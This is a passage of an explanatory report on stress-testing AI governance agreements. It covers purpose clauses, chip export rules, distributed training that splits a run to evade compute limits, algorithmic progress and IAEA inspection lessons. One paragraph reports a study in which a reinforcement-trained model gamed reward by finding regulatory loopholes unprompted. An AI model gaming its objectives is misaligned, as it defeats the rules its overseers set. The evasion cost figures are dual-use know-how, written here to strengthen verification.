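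These gaps are mostly predictions. In June 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies avoiding the Act in these ways, and no court had yet interpreted it. Much of their evidence comes from other fields. For example, when the EU regulated genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover. The closest they come to a current case is AI companies describing their models as general-purpose while also offering them to schools. A system designed for education would carry heavier duties. Yew and colleagues suggest only that avoidance "may already be happening" here, and a company could easily market its models this way for ordinary commercial reasons.

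The lack of documented cases doesn't show that the Act is well drafted, either. The 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so firms are unlikely to have been caught evading them yet.

### Naming substances or naming purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban based on purpose with lists of named chemicals, two approaches that negotiators often treat as alternatives. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless a party intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The three lists, known as schedules, determine what the parties must declare and what inspectors routinely visit.

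When the convention came into force in 1997, its schedules omitted Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had publicly revealed the programme in 1992. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules. Stockpiling them for use as weapons had been illegal throughout, because the convention banned chemical weapons by purpose. If it had banned only the substances on its schedules, a party could have stockpiled Novichoks legally for more than 22 years.

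Even the longer list was incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, reported that the substance in his samples resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. The purpose clause covered this substance too.

Leaving Novichoks off the lists still did damage, because the parties had no routine duty to declare them and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them. A purpose clause can make something illegal without helping anyone find it. Lists and thresholds in an AI agreement would likewise show inspectors where to look, but a ban that consisted only of numbers would invite people to design around it, as manufacturers did when they redesigned chips to fit American export rules.

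Broad purpose clauses create uncertainty, which is a serious objection to them. The manager of a chemical plant can check a list in five minutes, but a clause about intentions leaves honest people guessing how someone else will read it. Companies may give up harmless work to be safe, and officials can apply a vague clause only to firms they dislike. The problem is worse in treaties because rival governments often have no court they both accept, so each can interpret the clause in its own favour. Purpose is also hard to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a purpose clause without any lists, but the same work on a germ can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

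The chemical convention reduces the uncertainty in two ways that an AI agreement could copy. Its test of quantity gives inspectors something to measure, since a few grams of nerve agent could be for testing gas masks but several tonnes could not. Its lists settle most ordinary cases, so few companies need to argue about purpose. The EU similarly backs its test of significant change with a fraction, and its 10²⁵ presumption with a power to designate smaller models. Drafters could also let a developer ask for a binding answer before starting a project, as many tax authorities do. With those protections, a purpose clause seems worth the remaining uncertainty for the largest developers, who have the resources to ask and could do the most harm. The agreement could guarantee in writing that the clause will not apply to small developers far below any threshold.

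### Using AI to search for loopholes

A hostile reading finds only the loopholes the reader can imagine, and expert lawyers are expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to get AI to find loopholes, often in tax law, where they can check its answers against schemes that people have already discovered. An article in Tax Notes (2022) proposed that congressional staff run every tax bill through an AI tool before the vote and amend any language that created new ways to avoid tax.

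The same researchers later tested whether language models could devise tax-avoidance strategies. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 American strategies from public sources. For each one, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work. One of these, from OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared to be new, because the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions or tax documents. They believe it is the first publicly disclosed tax strategy from a language model, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026).

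Models were much worse at recognising failures. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked models whether it was arguably viable. Three newer reasoning models accepted 12, 14 and 20 of the broken strategies. A tester who used such a model would still need lawyers to throw out the bad suggestions. The researchers also made the task easier by giving the models the right passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law. A treaty is short enough for a model to read in full, although the model would also need the domestic laws that put the treaty into effect.

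In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected tax and company laws into formal rules, then used a program to explore thousands of ways for a multinational to arrange its subsidiaries. Two provisions of Dutch law turned up unusually often in the most profitable arrangements. Both are part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between roughly 2000 and 2020. The researchers already knew about the scheme when they chose which laws to translate, so the result shows that the method can recover a known loophole, but not that it would find an unknown one.

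*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes the test closest to reviewing a draft treaty. Lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation, such as a slightly narrower definition that made normally illegal conduct legal. Six AI models then had to find the flaws as if they were reviewing the law for Australia's parliamentary drafters. The best model succeeded only 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, but more capable models have since replaced all six.

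*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model found loopholes without being told to look for them. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, in simulations of 72 rule systems. Thirty-two of these were real regulations with their historical repairs removed. The researchers told the model what would earn points, and it rediscovered the gaps behind 61% of the historical repairs. In a simulation of airline ticketing, a single strategy matched nine of the ten rule changes on the researchers' list.

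The training may have contributed less than the headline figure suggests. The original model found 54% of the gaps when asked for many answers, and with the same method it beat the trained model by 61% to 52% in the fictional rule systems. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have encountered them before the experiment. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real-world damage.

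Their findings about repairs are more useful to drafters. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, but the model kept finding more in five simulations that ran for 100 rounds. Many of the new rules banned the visible behaviour but left the reason for it in place, so the model continued under wording that satisfied the rule. A drafter who bans one named trick should expect a well-advised party to do the same, and should ask what made the trick worthwhile.

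Simulations can search for loopholes in procedures as well as in texts. In *LegalSim*, software agents fighting simulated lawsuits discovered tactics that were procedurally valid but harmful to the legal system, such as driving up an opponent's costs. If an AI treaty had an appeals process, a party could similarly use appeals to delay an inspection until a training run had finished.

Other work is still at the stage of ideas. In *Red Teaming the Law*, Yew and Demirchyan treat matching a regulation's text to its goals as a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. The players are presumably a drafter who changes the words and a regulated party who tries to evade them. Yew and Demirchyan describe the work as early-stage, and their abstract gives no results. The model is also limited because a drafter could win by banning nearly everything, and both sides would then lose the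 harmless uses. Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* recommends that the United States have a standing team of people and AI systems review every technology policy before issuing it. It describes past workarounds, including Iran's use of front companies to evade export controls, but describes no trial of the proposed team.

Nobody has shown that AI can find the important gaps in an arms control treaty, but trying would be cheap. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spent three hours checking each of 72 AI suggestions, the review would cost $216,000. If a quarter of the suggestions held up, as in the tax study, the drafters would have 18 gaps to close. The other parties can run the same search and repeat it with better models after everyone has signed, so the agreement needs a fast way to change its lists and definitions. The chemical weapons schedules did not include Novichoks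 until 27 years after Mirzayanov revealed the programme.

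## Testing a numerical limit

Training compute is an attractive basis for a numerical limit. It is objective, developers can estimate it before a run begins, and inspectors can verify it afterwards, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out. But even a clear, carefully chosen limit can fail. A manufacturer can design a product to fall just under it, or a developer can split a large activity into parts that each fall under it. Even without such evasion, better technology can gradually make the permitted amount as dangerous as the forbidden amount used to be.

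### Designing a product to fit the rule

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured warships to 10,000 tons, far too little for a conventional battleship. German designers saved weight with diesel engines and welded hulls, which let them fit six 11-inch guns. The first of these "pocket battleships", launched in 1931, could outgun any cruiser and outrun almost any battleship. The ships also weighed more than Germany admitted, so Germany combined avoidance with some evasion.

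Nvidia did something similar within the law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,992.

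Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. For the Chinese market, the company kept the A100's score but slowed its links to 400 gigabytes a second, and called the result the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered by the 2022 rule? | Covered by the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
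| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | just under 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

For some months, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a chip that scored more than three times the limit. Slow links between chips make it harder to train one model on thousands of them, but engineers can write software that exchanges less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

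In October 2023 the department removed link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered. That covered the A800 and the H800. The new rule also covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Otherwise, manufacturers could have sold several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, to do the work of one large one. A second tier covered many chips that scored 2,400 or more.

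Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400. It had more memory than an H100, which made it good at running trained models, but the rule did not measure memory. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

A tester can look for this kind of gap by asking which of the measured qualities a designer could most easily give up. In the 2022 rule it was link speed. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a chip that stayed below either one escaped it. A rule that covers any product reaching either limit is harder to design around, but it also catches more harmless products. The tester should also consider how quickly gaps can be closed. A single government, acting alone, took a year to close the first gap and another 18 months to deal with the H20. Treaty parties who have to agree on each change would probably take longer.

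### Splitting a training run into permitted parts

People who want to hide money from the authorities sometimes divide a large deposit into several small ones, each below the amount that a bank must report. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe an AI equivalent, which they call compute structuring. A developer divides one training run among several sites or cloud providers so that none of them handles enough computing to attract attention.

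The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a good case for a full test, because it gives exact limits and researchers at the same institute have since attacked it. Its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and its duty to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents are supposed to support each other. Inspectors may not find a cluster of 16 chips, but by the drafters' estimate its owner would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with it. (They arrive at two years rather than five by assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.)

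Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to leave hobbyists alone, since that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be hard to enforce. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The draft therefore depends heavily on small clusters being too slow to matter, which they are only if each cluster works alone.

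The text already forbids small sites to work together. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or share a task over any network. Splitting a training run between sites would therefore be evasion, not avoidance, and better wording alone would not stop it. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the weakness was in enforcement, because if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

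### How much a split run would cost

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a computer model to estimate what such a run would cost and how good the result would be. He assumes a well-funded developer whose sites each stay within the draft's original limit, and a government actively looking for them. The sites communicate over ordinary home internet connections, about 250 times slower than the 25 gigabits per second in the draft.

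Chips training a model in a data centre normally exchange corrections to it constantly. In the methods Rahman considers, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them, and continue training. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce the need for synchronisation by a factor of 500.

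The savings in communication come at a price, which the model calculates in two steps:

useful operations = operations performed × efficiency

equivalent ordinary run = useful operations × quality adjustment

Efficiency falls mainly because averaging many copies works less well than training one, but also because the copies drift apart between exchanges and compression loses some information. Efficiency is about 80% with two sites and 37% with 34. The quality adjustment reflects a shortage of memory. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and amount of data, but a small site cannot hold a large model. The developer therefore trains a model that is too small on too much data, or splits a larger model across sites and loses efficiency in another way.

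These are Rahman's cheapest arrangements for three legal thresholds: the draft treaty's ban, the EU's presumption, and the level at which California's SB 53 begins to regulate developers.

| Useful operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
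| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column matters most to a government that fears the finished model. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ useful operations multiplies the cost by more than 120 but increases the equivalent run only about threefold. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets roughly what an efficient data centre would produce with as much compute as outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. (Rahman thinks the adjustment is too harsh on models trained on moderately too much data, but here the excess is about fiftyfold.) Splitting a run is therefore a poor way to reach the frontier, but many companies and every government could afford the $1.6 million needed to break the draft treaty's ban this way.

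All three arrangements would take about two years, and Rahman's reason for allowing so long applies to other agreements too. In a fast-moving field, a long training run is a mistake, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. An earlier model by the research group Epoch puts the longest sensible run at

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. (They are continuous rates, so a threefold yearly gain counts as ln 3, or about 1.1.) With no agreement in force, hardware improves 1.37 times a year, software 3 times and spending 3.5 times, and T is about four and a half months. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes growth of only 6%, 50% and 3%, and T rises to about two years. So an agreement that succeeds in slowing AI also makes a slow, secret run more worthwhile.

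Rahman says a six-month limit would not change his conclusion, but the developer would need more hardware. His two-site arrangement would get less than halfway to 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

### How far the model goes beyond the experiments

Nobody has published a training run of this kind at any of the three sizes. The largest that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. Its results, released after he had built the first version of his model, were encouraging for his approach because they beat several of his assumptions. But most of his efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. He extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies.

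The estimates are therefore much more reliable in some rows than in others. The $1.6 million figure looks fairly solid, because two sites are well within the range of the experiments and 10²⁴ FLOP is only about twice what Covenant-72B used. The $3.8 billion figure depends on a run about 200 times larger than any that researchers have demonstrated, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale. Under one set of cautious assumptions, with each model split into eight parts and 2,000 sites, the equivalent run shrinks by almost half. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never has to reuse any, which he admits is generous. However, research continues at Google and elsewhere, and better methods would lower the costs.

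### Which countermeasures would work

Rahman rates six ways to prevent or detect a split run. The ratings are his own judgements, not outputs of the model.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that also checks locations | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
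| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. A registry works well because a split run is less efficient than an ordinary one and so needs more chips in total. Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment. Watching internet traffic achieves little because most of it is encrypted and the volumes are unremarkable. None of the six rates "high" against a state, the kind of party a treaty most needs to restrain.

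Chips already in use can't report their locations, and Rahman says most could not be adapted to do so. The draft treaty also doesn't require a full registry, only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips outside registered clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain unaccounted for. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is a run with thousands of chips, but the cheapest way to break their ban requires 32.

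### The memory limit and what it leaves open

MIRI responded by changing the definition of a cluster, which had measured only computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered site could have held a much larger model than the drafters expected. Governments would now have to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Because exceeding one limit is enough, the new definition avoids the mistake in the 2022 export rule.

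According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also finds a fivefold increase in sites but estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. Neither cost increase would stop a government, or even a large company, that was already willing to spend $31 million.

The additional sites matter more. Suppose inspectors or informants have a 1% chance of discovering any given site during the run, independently of the others. They would then have a 29% chance of finding at least one of 34 sites, and an 82% chance of finding at least one of 170. Finding a site would give inspectors a place to start investigating, though it would not by itself prove that the site belonged to an illegal run.

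The repaired draft still has a problem when the test is run again. Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10²⁴ FLOP has exactly as much memory as the amendment allows, so the amendment would not cover it. Breaking the treaty's own ban would still cost $1.6 million and require two sites, which gives inspectors a 2% chance of detection on the same assumptions. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with so many technicians that somebody would talk. No arrangement in Rahman's table uses close to that many sites, and a handful of loyal employees could look after two.

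Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of halving the limit to eight H100-equivalents. This would force the developer to use at least four sites, but it would raise the chance of discovery only to about 4%. A full registry of chips would raise it more.

The draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but it also limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. A single unregistered cluster could break this limit without splitting the training. If 16 H100s need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, they need 73 days to reach 10²³. Rahman focuses on the first and heaviest stage of training because it is the hardest to split, and notes that later stages are easier. The lower limit may matter more for a developer who can download a powerful model.

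A developer could also split training over time. The draft applies its limits to each training run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. On a literal reading, ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP each would need no approval, although one run of the same total size would. An inspector could argue that the ten runs were a single process, but the draft would be safer if it counted all further training of a model towards the limit.

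### When technology outgrows the number

Developers keep finding better training methods, data and designs that let them reach the same ability with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of g each year, then after t years developers can stay within a fixed limit and reach an ability that would originally have taken gᵗ times as many operations as the limit allows.

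Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3 for g. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Barnett's own institute, MIRI, published in December 2025. A value of 16, from the middle of the range, is a useful illustration.

| Yearly gain (g) | Gain after three years | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then matches an original run of |
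|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 16 | about 4,100 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 60 | 216,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

After three years at the slowest rate, the draft treaty's limit would permit a model that would once have needed slightly more compute than GPT-4 is thought to have used. At the middle rate, it would permit a model that would once have needed several times the compute of the largest training run known in 2025.

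The same uncertainty affects the argument about whether a limit of 16 chips is too strict. Critics can point out that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years of progress would cut that time to about 73 years at the slowest rate, which supports the critics, but to six months at the middle rate.

The higher rates may not continue under an agreement. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers can copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs, so they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the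 slowest rate. An agency that relied on a smooth trend might get no warning of the next such jump.

Some of the erosion would happen before a treaty took effect. MIRI expected its draft to come into force one or two years after publication, if at all. Training DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from January 2025, took about four times the compute allowed by the proposed limit. At the slowest rate, the compute needed to match it would have fallen below the limit after about 15 months, by the spring of 2026. MIRI calls this limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

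A limit on training also does not count gains from inference. A developer can get the results of a larger model by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Someone who trained a model just below the limit could therefore recover some of the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous gains require a lot of inference, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. But the inspectors would then have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary use, which is harder than checking whether a new model is in training. Scher and colleagues did not include such checks because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much through inference alone, a judgement that needs revisiting for every new generation of models.

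### Which losses governments could undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new ways of building or running AI that need much less training compute. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help.

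He rates six as difficult to reverse. Governments could lose track of existing chips or of new production, distributed training could improve, and restrictions on research could fail. Society could also come to depend on AI, or power could spread among more countries. He thinks governments could reverse the other four, which are tampering with chip monitors, AI companies' political influence, refusal to accept international verification, and weak deterrence.

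He reasons that governments can change hardware and policies but can't recall knowledge or files. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The ratings are one researcher's opinions, and he offers no method for checking them. Some could be too pessimistic. For example, AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a stock of untracked chips would shrink if governments controlled new production. But algorithmic progress would make each surviving chip more useful to anyone cheating.

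A good way to rank gaps of similar size is by how easily negotiators could fix them later. They can repair a weak inspection procedure at their next meeting, but they can't withdraw a training method that thousands of people have read. A gap that can't be fixed later deserves attention before the agreement starts, even if nobody seems likely to exploit it soon.

### Comparing the repairs

Drafters could include a procedure for revising the limit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. Either country could therefore restore an outdated limit that benefits it by vetoing the change.

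A stronger version would reduce the limit on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop, so neither could block the reductions alone. Choosing the schedule would be difficult. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year while methods improved by a factor of 16, the limit would be about 150 times too high after three years. The technical body could adjust the schedule by testing the models that developers train with its approval, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But a party that had secretly found a better method would not use it in a run that inspectors were watching. Companies would also object, with some justification, to buying equipment that they might lose the legal right to use freely a year later.

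Setting a lower limit at the start avoids these later arguments. It buys time, and the amount is easy to calculate. A limit k times lower lasts longer by

ln k / ln g years

Cutting the limit tenfold therefore gains about two years if g is 3, ten months if it is 16, and seven months if it is 60. It also means losing harmless and valuable models, and a government that doubts the danger will see little reason to accept that loss. Lower limits are also harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. In Rahman's results, a cheater needs 34 sites to pass 10²⁵ FLOP but only two to pass 10²⁴.

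The same applies to the size of unregistered clusters. To keep protection constant against progress at the slowest rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would soon have to monitor computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it wrong anyway.

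They therefore want to slow progress itself by restricting research. Their draft covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on distributed training and more efficient AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Developers who need approval for a training run could use only methods on an approved list. Barnett argues that some such restrictions are necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

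This repair addresses the cause of the problem, but it is the most intrusive and the hardest to verify. The draft leaves research on specific applications free, so restricted work could be presented as exempt, a common problem with research exemptions. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" in the list of restricted research would invite legal disputes. The restrictions also conflict with free speech. Since 1946 American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In AI, many of the relevant methods are already public.

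Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. That is plausible while people do the research, but if AI systems can do most of it, tracking people will reveal much less.

Even drafters who favour research restrictions don't expect them to work perfectly. After corresponding with Scher's group, Rahman assumed that software would still improve by 50% a year under their treaty. A fixed limit would then permit the equivalent of 3.4 times as much compute after three years and 58 times as much after ten, so the agreement would still need scheduled reductions, though modest ones. To keep pace over the first three years, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five, instead of to less than one.

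## Looking for capacity outside the monitored system

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only on the chips they know about, so a tester has to ask how the regime would find the others. Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of looking for hidden sites, and they began searching seriously only after a failure.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an early member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors in. Twice a year they went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The areas they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq was meanwhile trying to build a bomb, and did some of the work in buildings next to the ones under inspection (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional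 to the Agreement(s)*). Iraq appeared to be meeting all its obligations (Washington Institute, 2002, *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA*).

Under the inspection agreements of the time, inspectors normally saw only agreed points inside declared facilities. This let them establish what the IAEA calls correctness, meaning that everything a state has declared is where it should be. They did this well, and Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of declared material under these agreements. Completeness, meaning that the state has declared everything, got far less attention. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments saw such requests as confrontational. The agency also needed a compelling case, which was hard to make with so little information about undeclared places.

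Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War changed this. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors such wide powers that one later spoke of "dream conditions for verification", according to *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

The search was still difficult. In May 1991 the first team found that Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered rubble to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far bigger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Just after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project then studied photographs of Tarmiya. The discs were giant magnets that Iraq had used there to enrich uranium, a method the United States had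 given up decades earlier.

Guards refused to let the second team into the military camp where Iraq had taken the magnets. When the inspectors got in three days later, the magnets were gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Thorne writes that in July Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

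The inspectors in this case needed the right to go anywhere, a defeated government, aerial photographs and some luck. A normal treaty gives inspectors much less, which is awkward for anyone designing an AI agreement.

### What changed afterwards

The IAEA's first fix, in 1992, was to require much earlier notice of new facilities. Until then, a state had to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build almost the whole plant without telling anyone.

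The larger repair was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors access to every building on a declared site. A participant in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, another PNNL oral history, recalls that after Tuwaitha no proposal without this access made any sense. States must also report on the rest of their nuclear industry, from mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and on exports of such equipment. If this information is inconsistent, inspectors can ask to visit other places and take environmental samples, which can contain traces of nuclear work.

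The protocol also has gaps. States have to accept it separately, and as of March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had done so, but six others that had more than one nuclear facility had not, including Iran and Brazil. Negotiators dropped a plan to verify imports as well as exports, and left out equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. According to the Washington Institute, sampling can detect a small enrichment plant from no more than about 30 kilometres away, even in good weather. Each sampling point therefore covers at most 2,800 square kilometres, and covering Iran would take nearly 600 points.

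Inspectors for an AI agreement can copy most of the nuclear inspectors' methods, but not environmental sampling. Sampling works because uranium enrichment releases particles that hardly anything else produces, whereas a data centre releases heat and noise, as many ordinary buildings do.

The text was approved six years after the discovery in Iraq, and Rosenthal and colleagues think the circumstances helped. Other governments were alarmed, the United States pushed hard, and Iraq was in no position to object. The parties to an AI agreement shouldn't assume they could add a similar protocol later. They would do better to include access to whole sites, and a way to visit undeclared ones, from the beginning.

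### Listing every route to the forbidden result

The IAEA now plans its work in each country by studying how that country could get material for a bomb, a method called acquisition path analysis. By the end of 2022 the agency had tailored plans for 133 states, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014), a paper by IAEA staff, describes four steps in the analysis. Analysts first collect what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear industry. They then map every technically plausible route to weapons material, including diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant and building a secret one. Next they judge what the state would have to do at each step of a route, and whether it could. Finally, they estimate how long each route would take.

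The agency uses the results to decide where to send inspectors. It sets targets for detecting individual steps so that together the targets cover each route well enough. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe software called Pathfinder that helps different teams do this consistently. In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) express the method mathematically. They treat the routes as a network, find the paths through it, and assess them strategically.

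The arithmetic for one route is simple. If inspectors have a chance p₁ of noticing the first step, p₂ of noticing the second, and so on, and these chances are independent, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Here is how it might look for a forbidden training run. The percentages are invented, and the routes are only outlines.

| Route | Chance of noticing each step | Chance of detection |
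|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitored chips | Falsify the declared work 60%, pass a later audit 50% | 80% |
| Divert new chips | Remove them from factory accounts 50%, move them 20%, run a hidden site 30% | 72% |
| Keep old chips undeclared | Omit them from the declaration 20%, run a hidden site 30% | 44% |

A careful cheat takes the last route. If the regime spent its whole budget on better instruments in monitored data centres, it could raise the first figure from 80% to 95% without changing this cheat's chance of being caught. If it instead got better at finding hidden sites, raising that figure from 30% to 50%, the chance of detection would rise to 60% on the last route and 80% on the middle one, because both involve a hidden site.

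The method depends on a complete list of routes and accurate estimates of how long each would take. In Iraq's case, many people would have left the magnets off the list because they considered the technique obsolete. Thorne concluded that inspectors should not rule anything out. The time estimates are also uncertain and open to bias, and a wrong one leads inspectors to look in the wrong place. For AI, new training methods can also shorten a route in a few months, so the analysis needs redoing often, perhaps every time the technical body reviews its thresholds.

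### Three problems for an AI agreement

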